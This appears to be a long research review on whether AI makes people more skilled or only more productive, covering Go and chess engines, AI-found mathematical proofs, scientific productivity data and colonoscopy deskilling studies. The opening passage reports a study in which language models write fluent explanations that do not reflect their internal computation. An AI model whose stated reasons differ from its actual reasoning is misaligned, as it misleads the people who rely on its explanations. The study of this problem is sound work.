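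A language model can hold the right information internally and still write an explanation that doesn't reflect it. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models so that a simple classifier could predict a checking program's verdict from the activations behind an explanation. In Go, with KataGo as the checker, the classifier picked the right one of ten win-rate bands 81% of the time. In a test with computer code, it was right 98.6% of the time, yet the model's fluent explanations described unrelated algorithms. Larger models may fail this way less often.

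Better evidence comes from changing something and seeing whether the decision changes too. Players can do this on the board with any engine, without access to the network. If the bishop move to g5 supposedly works because it draws Black's pawn to h6, they can put the pawn back on h7 and have the engine re-evaluate the queen sacrifice. This tests whether the reason is true of the position.

Researchers can make similar changes to the activations. In an artificial task, Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced the activations behind one explanation with those from another. The model's conclusion changed to match in 73–89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the special training. Schut and colleagues pushed AlphaZero's activations along the directions for known strategic themes, and it solved more puzzles on those themes. The same check on the new concepts would show whether AlphaZero uses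 them to choose moves.

Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might just copy Leela's move and generate a reason afterwards. They gave it 1,000 positions, each with at least five good moves, and it chose a different move from Leela's in 538. That makes copying unlikely, but it doesn't show that the written reasons determine QUEEN's choice. These disagreements also make it harder to learn from Leela, the stronger network, because an explanation of QUEEN's move doesn't explain Leela's.

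Learners need explanations that help them choose better moves in positions they haven't seen. Amateurs graded LoGos's explanations and a language model graded QUEEN's, but no student took a test after studying either. A trial could give one group of players an engine's moves and main lines, and another group the same material with written explanations. Both groups would then play new positions without help, immediately and again months later. If a third group received generic commentary instead and improved as much as the group with written explanations, the specific reasons in those explanations would not be what helped.

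## Has AI made scientists better, or only more productive?

AI has made many scientists more productive, and people have learned from its mathematical discoveries. It is much less clear that scientists have become better at research when they work without AI, because most of the evidence for its benefits comes from work done using it.

Scientists can use a result supplied by an AI, such as a proof or the shape of a protein, and may also work out why it holds and extend it. Neither would show that they have become better at working without AI. Publications can't show this either, because they reflect the abilities of both the scientists and their tools, unlike tournament games in Go and chess.

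### From a pattern to a theorem

Mathematicians were learning from AI before it could write research-level proofs. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies and colleagues looked for a link between two ways of describing knots. One uses geometric measurements, such as the volume of the space around the knot, and the other includes a whole number called the signature. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry. Its predictions were far better than chance, so there had to be a link, and they depended mainly on three of the measurements. The mathematicians combined those three into a new quantity and conjectured that it stays close to twice the signature. They found counterexamples to their first version, then proved a corrected one.

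The network provided only a hint. People formed the conjecture, found the exceptions and wrote the proof, so by the end they understood the result.

Later systems did more of the work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried one of them, AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work. The system made the mathematicians more productive by letting them work faster and on a wider range of problems.

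### Unit distances

By 2026 AI systems were supplying whole proofs, and understanding them had become a separate task. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid has slightly more than *n* such pairs, and Erdős thought no arrangement could do much better. His conjectured upper limit was *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The model proved that some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+*ε*) pairs, where *ε* is a fixed positive number.

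Nine mathematicians then rewrote the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They describe their version as somewhat simpler and more general than the model's. It starts from a lattice, a regular array with the same steps available from every point. A flat grid has few steps of any one length, so the proof uses lattices in many dimensions, where every point has a position in each of *f* separate planes. The lattice can be chosen so that at least *u*^*f* steps, for some number *u*, have length exactly 1 in every plane. If you take the lattice points in a bounded region and keep only their positions in one plane, each of those steps between them joins two points one unit apart. The number of steps and the number of points both grow exponentially with *f*, so if *u* is large enough to make up for steps that lead out of the region,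 the number of pairs one unit apart per point is at least the number of points raised to a fixed power, *ε*.

The mathematicians' changes show that they understood the proof. The model had used many prime numbers at once to get enough steps, so it had to balance the number of primes carefully against the size of other quantities. After reading this argument, Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime is enough if it appears to a high power. The group's worked example uses the prime 101. They call the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect, which they could judge only by knowing what each step is for.

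Sawin also made the result much stronger. The exponent in the group's example is 1 + *ε*, where *ε* is about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. At that value, the formula guarantees ten times as many pairs as points only when the number of points has about 1.6 × 10³⁷ digits. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), he raised *ε* to about 0.014, so a 71-digit number of points is enough.

Experts could do this quickly partly because they already knew the ideas involved. Alon and colleagues trace the main ones to earlier work in number theory, and others had already used similar lattices to design codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit in this problem.

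The same approach soon produced a counterexample to another Erdős conjecture, which says that any finite set of numbers must have either nearly as many different pairwise sums as possible or nearly as many different products. On 28 May the Stanford mathematician Carl Schildkraut presented the counterexample, built from the same kind of high-dimensional number systems, in a talk titled *The sum-product conjecture over the reals is false* (2026). An unsigned manuscript on Anthropic's website, *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n²⁻ᵉ sum–product bound over R*, reaches the same conclusion by a similar route. The idea could have spread through people, AI systems or both, so this is weaker evidence of human learning than Sawin's simplification. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, then explained the two counterexamples side by side in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026) to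 give readers some intuition for why they work.

### A counterexample taken apart

The Jacobian conjecture shows in more detail how people can learn from an AI's answer. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points close enough together can't land in the same place. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that no two points could then land in the same place, however far apart, and that another polynomial map would reverse the first.

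On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's model Claude Fable. The counterexample is a polynomial map that turns three numbers into three others. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified it by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Within a day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had also checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

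Checking the map does not explain why it exists. For three arbitrary polynomials of degree seven, the determinant can have 1,330 coefficients, and all but one must be zero. The polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Terence Tao makes this point in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), though he gives 1,299 conditions, apparently a slip, and counts the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial. Either way, a blind search would have had almost no chance of finding the map.

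Other mathematicians soon explained the example geometrically, and Tao rewrote their explanation with as little advanced machinery as he could. His version starts with multiplication. Take a linear polynomial *L* = *as* + *bt* and a quadratic *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*², and multiply them to get a cubic. Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which of its three factors was *L*. For example, *s*²*t* − *t*³/4 equals *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2), so it can arise in three ways. Following Tao's change of variables backwards shows that these are the three points that Fable's map sends to the same place:

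| Point in Fable's map | *L* | *Q* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, −1/4) | *t* | (*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | *s* − *t*/2 | *t*(*s* + *t*/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(*s* + *t*/2) | −*t*(*s* − *t*/2) |

Pairs that are close together never have the same product. If *L* and *Q* change slightly, the roots of the cubic move slightly, and the root that came from *L* can still be identified as long as *Q* does not share it. Multiplication is therefore one-to-one near each pair but three-to-one overall, which is what a counterexample needs.

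The dimensions still have to match. *L* and *Q* have five coefficients between them and a cubic has four, whereas Fable's map has three numbers on each side. Doubling *L* and halving *Q* doesn't change the product, so Tao fixes their scale with the condition

*a*²*e* − *abd* + *cb*² = 1

The left-hand side is zero exactly when *L* and *Q* share a root, so this condition also keeps their roots apart. He then keeps only the cubics in which the coefficient of *s*²*t* is 1, which means

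*ad* + *bc* = 1

Five unknowns and two equations leave three degrees of freedom, but there may still be no polynomial change of variables that turns the set of solutions into ordinary three-dimensional space. If *a* is not zero, *b* and *c* can take any values, and the equations then determine *d* and *e*. If *a* is zero, the equations reduce to *cb*² = 1 and *bc* = 1, which force *b* = *c* = 1 and leave *d* and *e* free. Each value of *a* therefore gives a plane of solutions. Tao finds explicit polynomial formulas that join these planes into ordinary three-dimensional space. Writing the multiplication in the new coordinates gives Fable's map, apart from trivial changes.

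Tao can follow every step, but he writes that he does "not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why this choice of cubics works when others don't.

Others extended the result. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) reports that by the day after the announcement, a mathematician named Gallagher had a method for building maps that typically send any chosen number of points, three or more, to the same place. The paper adds new families of counterexamples in every dimension from three up that are not equivalent to the earlier examples. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts with *x* + *x*²*y*, a polynomial that can't produce a counterexample in two dimensions, adds the term *x*³*z*, and looks for two more polynomials to complete a three-dimensional map.

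Not every explanation went as deep. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong use simple properties to explain which terms appear in Fable's map, but they don't explain the coefficients. Their explanation would not be enough to build a new example. The new families are better evidence of learning, just as good play in an unfamiliar position is better evidence in Go than a memorised opening. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open, so mathematicians can also try the new ideas on a harder problem.

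### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis shows how large the gap can be between having a proof and understanding it. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. It is that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. If there were zeros further to the right, the primes could be more irregular. When no zero has a real part above *θ*, the number of primes up to *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most about *x*^*θ*, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. For *x* = 10¹⁶, this bound is about 10⁸ when *θ* is 1/2 and 10¹⁴ when *θ* is 7/8.

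OpenAI published a proof of the 7/8 version, called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October 2026 as one of 377 results. By 19 October number theorists had worked through it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof relied partly on techniques from Alexander Dunn, who called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". As with unit distances, experts could follow the proof quickly because they already knew most of its parts.

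Mathematicians then used it in several ways that required different amounts of understanding:

- *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) takes the 7/8 result as an assumption and improves the upper bound on a related constant from 0.2 to 0.13963. This did not require examining OpenAI's proof, and the paper acknowledges that nobody had done so for it.
- *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reworks the proof itself. It keeps the original formulas, varies their parameters and gets below 7/8. OpenAI's Codex helped with the search for better bounds.
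- *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) credits a person with the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol with the first proof and the same person with improving it.

The full hypothesis superseded the first two of these improvements within weeks. It implies that the constant in the first paper is exactly zero, since earlier work had shown that it can't be negative. Whatever people learned while reworking the proof may last longer than the bounds they obtained.

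On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and no paper explained it. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then said that was a joke and the true length was 60,000.

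It took one day to establish that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the right statement and that several independent checking programs accept it. It ends by looking forward to work that will explain the new ideas. The mathematician Abouzaid had drawn the same distinction between checking a proof and understanding it when he discussed another of Alpöge's proofs. He told Quanta Magazine that a computer-checked version was making people confident in the statement, but that the effort to digest the proof had "just begun".

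The online guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into two halves. The hard half bounds certain sums over the primes, and the fairly familiar half shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would make the sums exceed that bound. Roughly, a zero with real part 0.6 would make the sums oscillate by about *x*^0.6. The bound is *x*^(1/2+9*ε*), where *ε* can be as small as you like, and it holds over stretches of arbitrarily large *x*. Setting *ε* to 0.001 gives a bound of *x*^0.509, which is too small to allow such oscillations. The same reasoning excludes every zero to the right of 1/2, and a symmetry of the zeta function excludes those to the left.

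Readable accounts of the familiar half of the proof soon appeared. Two days after the release, Rubinstein (2026) posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page draft guide written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the hypothesis from the ceiling but reduces the ceiling to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dated 2 December, gives a short derivation that also leaves the arithmetic bound unproved. Twelve days after the release, neither account had a full proof of the hard half.

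In only twelve days, the proof has already become much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein checked it and found no errors. But an AI can help shorten a proof without anyone learning much about it, so the line count is a better measure of progress toward a readable proof than of understanding.

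Mathematicians can use the result without reading the proof or waiting for an explanation of it. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems that hold if the hypothesis is true. All of those theorems now hold unconditionally.

### Are mathematicians better at mathematics?

These cases show that people learned about particular lattices, polynomial maps and prime sums, but not that they would now do better on an unrelated problem.

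The people who learned most were already experts. Sawin could simplify the unit distance proof because he knew a lot of number theory, and someone without that background would have gained much less from the proof. This resembles the finding that the best Go professionals follow engines most closely, but there are no before-and-after scores for individual mathematicians.

The experts also did much of their learning with AI's help. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian example and check several calculations. Alon and colleagues thank ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference, a much smaller contribution. Rubinstein's guide relied on three AI systems. Their understanding is no less real for this help, but the quality of their explanations doesn't show how well they would have managed alone.

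Yates suggests that if AI can generate huge numbers of proofs, producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck. Mathematicians might then spend more time explaining results and less time proving them, and so become better at explaining but not at proving.

### Laboratory science

In laboratory science, AI more often supplies an answer without an argument people could study. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system behind part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Hao, Xu and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* that this avoids the labour and cost of finding each structure by experiment. This clearly benefits biology, but it is evidence that AI can supply results, not that it makes biologists better. A biologist may use the time she saves to understand what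 the protein does, or she may get less practice at working out structures herself. We can't tell which from the number of structures or papers she produces.

AI's suggestions can also correct experts' beliefs about what is possible. Dharna and colleagues mention discovery algorithms that proposed experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Anyone who had dismissed such an experiment learned something about it when it worked, but that doesn't prove they would judge the next one better.

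MIT disavowed *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a widely reported study of AI in materials discovery, because the university had no confidence in the data. The paper had seemed to offer much stronger evidence.

### Forty-one million papers

Hao and colleagues looked for AI's effects across whole fields, using 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Measured against experts' labels, its F1 score was 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of papers using AI that the model flagged.

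Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Most of the citation gap comes from the larger number of papers, since AI users received only about 1.6 times as many citations per paper.

Most of these tools were far from superhuman. Support vector machines and principal component analysis, a statistical technique older than the computer, are among the most common methods in the sample. Large language models appear only in the last few years the study covers. Its main results are therefore about scientists who adopted many kinds of data-heavy methods, and may not apply to the systems of 2026.

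It is also hard to tell whether AI made these scientists productive or productive scientists took up AI. Hao and colleagues compared people in similar early-career positions, still found an advantage for those who used AI, and concluded that AI contributed to it. That comparison helps, but scientists with similar early records can still differ in ambition, funding, programming skill and access to data.

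Prolific scientists would also be overrepresented among AI users even if AI had no effect on output, because each paper is another chance to use it. Suppose each paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI. A scientist with 10 papers then has a 7% chance of having at least one AI paper, and a scientist with 30 has a 20% chance. Hao and colleagues also found that AI users were more prolific among scientists who publish continuously over many years. Limiting the comparison to that group should reduce this bias but would not remove it.

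The study also found that teams using AI were smaller, averaging 5.57 scientists instead of 6.90. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, meaning those who had not yet led a project, who averaged 1.99 per team instead of 2.89. Junior scientists who used AI took an expected 7.33 years to become project leaders, compared with 8.70 years for the others. They may have become capable sooner, but promotion could also speed up without any change in ability, because a team with fewer juniors for each established scientist has fewer people competing to lead the next project.

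### Did science become narrower?

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics using a model that turns each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. When they compared samples, the typical spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. AI papers also clustered more around a few central problems.

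The paper's summary describes this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. If scientists added 10 AI papers on one popular topic to a field of 1,000 papers on many topics, and changed nothing else, the AI papers would have a narrow range but the field would still cover everything it did before. The field becomes narrower only if AI draws people away from other topics. That could well be happening, but comparing AI papers with other papers can't show it. In Go, by contrast, researchers could see players abandon their old corner patterns.

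Some of the 4.63% may also come from shared vocabulary. Abstracts of AI papers use terms such as "neural network", which could place two papers closer together even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours.

Hao and colleagues also report that AI research is followed by 22% less engagement between scientists. They interpret this, together with the narrower range of topics, as a sign that AI is automating established fields rather than opening new ones. AI tools work best where data are plentiful, and researchers have usually gathered the most data on already popular problems.

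Better tools might broaden research rather than narrow it. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* presents a theoretical model in which AI is good at filling gaps between things that scientists already know. Suppose a chemist can study a compound very similar to a known one or a very different one. Without AI, studying the distant compound teaches her little about those in between. If AI can reliably fill the gap, the distant compound becomes the better choice, because one experiment yields knowledge about the whole range. Under some conditions, the model therefore predicts more novel research. The paper analyzes incentives and has no data on what scientists actually chose, so it shows only that narrowing is avoidable.

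### Hours saved and ideas left untested

AI can most obviously raise a scientist's output by saving time, but it would have to save a lot of it to explain the threefold gap in Hao and colleagues' data. If AI lets a scientist do her usual 45-hour week's work in 38 hours, and she spends the other seven on more of the same, her output rises by about 18%. To publish three times as much, she would have to do her old work in 15 hours. AI can also make new kinds of analysis possible. Unless it saves time or enables new analysis on a very large scale, much of the gap must have another source, such as differences between the scientists who chose to use AI and those who didn't.

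When AI speeds up the early stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking can become the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test eight of them, and now has twenty and tests ten. It runs 25% more tests, but its backlog grows by ten ideas a month instead of two.

A longer backlog can therefore lead to better science or merely to more mediocre ideas, depending on whether scientists can tell which ten of the twenty are worth testing. That judgement is part of their own ability, and neither the hours they save nor the length of the backlog measures it.

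### Testing scientists without AI

Publication counts can't replace a withdrawal test, which measures how well scientists work without AI. Mathematics would be a practical field for one. Researchers could randomly assign doctoral students to work with or without AI for a year, then give both groups new problems to solve alone. The proof assistant Lean could check any formal proofs, and experts who didn't know each student's group could judge partial progress. In laboratory science, participants could design an experiment or find a flaw in someone else's results.

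Such a test would still miss part of AI's effect, because students in the group without AI could also read Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample. Both groups would benefit from what AI has already added to mathematics, so the difference between them would measure only the effect of working with AI. Comparing students from before and after 2026 on the same problems would capture both effects, but it would also include the effects of any other changes in how universities teach.

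## When have experienced professionals lost skill after adopting AI?

The strongest evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics, though it is not very strong. After experienced doctors there began using AI on some days, they found fewer precancerous growths on the days they worked without it than they had before. Similar studies in Norway and Japan found no decline. The evidence for other professions is little more than interviews and small exercises.

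### Nineteen doctors in Poland

During a colonoscopy, the doctor draws a camera back through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

The AI marks anything on the video that looks like a growth. It helps many doctors, but it is not clearly superhuman. It can only mark what the doctor brings into view, and it doesn't warn a doctor who has skipped part of the bowel or moved too fast.

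The clinics installed the AI in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. This let Budzyń and colleagues test how doctors performed without the AI after they had started using it, though the trial wasn't designed for that. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

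The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

### Was it the doctors or the patients?

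The trial assigned AI days at random, but it could not randomise whether a patient came before or after the AI arrived. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the period after the AI arrived, against 795 in the period before. These figures leave out the screening work the doctors had stopped doing, so the doctors were not necessarily busier. But the extra patients may have been less urgent cases with fewer adenomas to find.

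When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the clinics introduced AI. They also point out that the second group included more men, who have more adenomas. By the study's figures, that difference alone should have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point. However, the reason for the examination is unknown in more than a third of the clinics' records, so the adjustment can't show whether the waiting-list patients were healthier in other ways. The records also don't show how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

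The results from days when the doctors used the AI fit either explanation. With its help, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it before the AI was introduced, although that difference could be chance. The AI may have made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas and the AI gave its usual modest help. A comparison with clinics that never installed the AI could have shown which explanation was right, because the screening programme stopped for them too, but the study included no such clinics.

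The fall was also uneven. The five women among the 19 doctors did about a quarter of the colonoscopies, but the drop in their rate from 37.5% to 22.4% accounts for about two thirds of the overall fall. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell most at those clinics, but it would explain the average fall only if the clinics as a whole had started with an unusually good three months.

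*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection: if doctors had lost skill, two related measures should also have fallen, but neither fell by a statistically significant amount. This argument is weak for the first measure, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a 20% drop, almost the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate. The second measure, the number of advanced adenomas (the most dangerous kind), stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Doctors may have missed only the less serious growths, but advanced ones are so rare that the study could have failed to detect a fall of nearly half in the number found.

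In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. That seems right, because although the fall is unlikely to be pure chance, a change in the patients could explain much of it.

### Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, so this study did not come from a rival team trying to contradict it.

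The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Three of them had a higher rate at the end than at the start, and three had a lower one. The seven less experienced doctors found more while using the AI, but showed no significant gain or loss afterwards. For the experienced group, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill.

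Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore disappear once the AI is gone. More simply, the AI may never have changed how the experienced Norwegians worked. They found no more growths with it than without it, so they had little reason to depend on it. The study also left out growths under 5 millimetres, where AI tends to help most and where a loss of vigilance might show first.

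The Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors also kept switching between working with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. It compares 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. So switching back and forth is not enough by itself to cause a loss of skill.

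However, three more years of practice could have hidden a small loss, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also wrongly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, since the Polish study included only experienced ones.

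| Study | Experienced doctors | When they worked without AI | Unaided detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 | On AI-off days, in the first months of use | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 | After giving up the AI | 28.3% before, 27.2% after (growths of 5 mm or more) |
| Okumura and colleagues | One centre, no novices | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |

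The Japanese data also started an argument about whether AI distracts doctors from serious growths. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that the doctors had found more high-grade adenomas without AI than with it (4.6% against 3.0%) and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers (1.8% against 0.7%). Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts, which were 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without AI, and 72 and 16 with it. With 2,356 patients in each group, 79 is 3.4%, not 4.6%. The published percentages would fit if they were shares of all the growths found, and AI could then lower them just by finding more harmless growths. The doctors still found almost twice as many cancers without AI, but Okumura argues that cancers averaging two centimetres across are hard to miss with or without AI, so the two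 groups of patients probably differed.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, rates the loss of unaided skill as a "signal", meaning it rests on a single study or on designs open to other explanations. Only the Polish study, of the review's nine main studies, tested experienced doctors this way. With the Norwegian and Japanese results added, the case for deskilling is weaker than the review suggests.

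### Other professions

Worry about losing skills to AI is much more common than studies that measure the loss. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses said they were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey doesn't show whether they had lost any.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) comes closer to testing for lost skill. It describes cancer specialists who used AI to plan radiation treatment. Some first noticed what the study calls "rusty intuitions", and later became worse at planning by hand and at checking plans. The researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists, the staff who work out radiation doses, to make a plan from scratch without AI. The exercise, which the researchers call informal, had too few people and no earlier scores to compare against, so it can't show how much skill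 anyone had lost. The study also found clinicians accepting the AI's suggestions against their own experience, which is a risk even for those who have lost no skill.

In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), one recruiter said that his team had used an AI-written scoring guide without reviewing it, and had ranked candidates badly as a result. The team may well have been able to spot the problems if anyone had looked. Other recruiters had used AI to learn new skills, so the interviews give mixed evidence on whether AI erodes skill.

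The clearest case of forgetting involves accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When their employer took the system away, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks, according to a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team that Lenharo describes.

Some lost skills may stop mattering. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because they can treat many of the complications with the newer methods. Doctors performing colonoscopies still need their detection skills, because they must find whatever the AI fails to mark.

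### How the skill might go

The most obvious explanation is lack of practice. *Ontological deskilling*, which reviews explanations of skill loss in medicine, describes how doctors who hand over a task lose the repetition and correction that kept them good at it. This fits the accountants well but the Polish doctors badly, because they still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without AI in the second period. After decades of experience, they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to spot an adenoma while doing nearly half the work unaided.

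Aviation offers better data on practice. In *Flying the needles* (2016), which Budzyń and colleagues cite as a parallel, Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The two groups flew different aircraft, and there were no earlier tests of the same pilots for comparison, but the result suggests that even very experienced people need to keep practising.

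A change in attention could take effect much faster. Doctors may stop searching the whole picture and wait for the AI to mark something. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, and a study of mammograms in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. Neither study shows that the habit persists when doctors know the AI is off, as it would have had to in Poland for this explanation to hold.

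In a letter about the Polish study, Davy van de Sande and colleagues at Erasmus University Medical Center suggest that doctors who search less may be shifting effort to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation". It is plausible, but the Polish study has no data showing whether doctors became better at those tasks.

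Loss of confidence is the least tested explanation. Eric Poon of Duke Health said at the conference Tanner reported on, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) measured three times people's self-reported confidence in solving problems and checking answers, and treated a loss of confidence on easier problems as a sign of eroding skill. But people can lose confidence without losing skill, or the reverse. None of the three colonoscopy studies reports how confident doctors felt without AI.

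If the Polish decline was real, a change in attention is the most likely cause. Doctors could probably reverse that change much faster than the accountants could relearn forgotten tasks. A fast reversal would also fit the Norwegian result. Researchers could test whether attention changed by tracking doctors' eye movements when they work without AI, both before and after they adopt it.

### Why Go is different

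Go professionals study with an engine at home but must play without it in tournaments, so any lost skill soon shows. In colonoscopy, doctors use AI during the procedure, and a hospital that has paid for it has little reason to turn it off, so lost skill can go unnoticed. The decline in Poland was noticed only because the AI was switched off on certain days for a trial.

Most evidence from hospitals is more like the study in Calafiore (2026), *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, which covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration facilities. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities that had the AI and fell slightly at those that didn't. This is good evidence that patients benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors did worse on days when it was off. That can't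 have inflated the rise here, because the comparison is with the same facilities before they had AI. But detection could have risen this much even if the 269 doctors who had the AI had lost some of their own skill, and the reported results include no test of how they would do without it.

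## Which conditions separate AI use that builds skill from use that erodes it?

AI is more likely to build skill when people still do the thinking that practice is meant to train. One large school trial supports this fairly directly. Most of the other proposed conditions, such as keeping study separate from performance, come from comparing Go and chess with medicine, and each has at least one counterexample.

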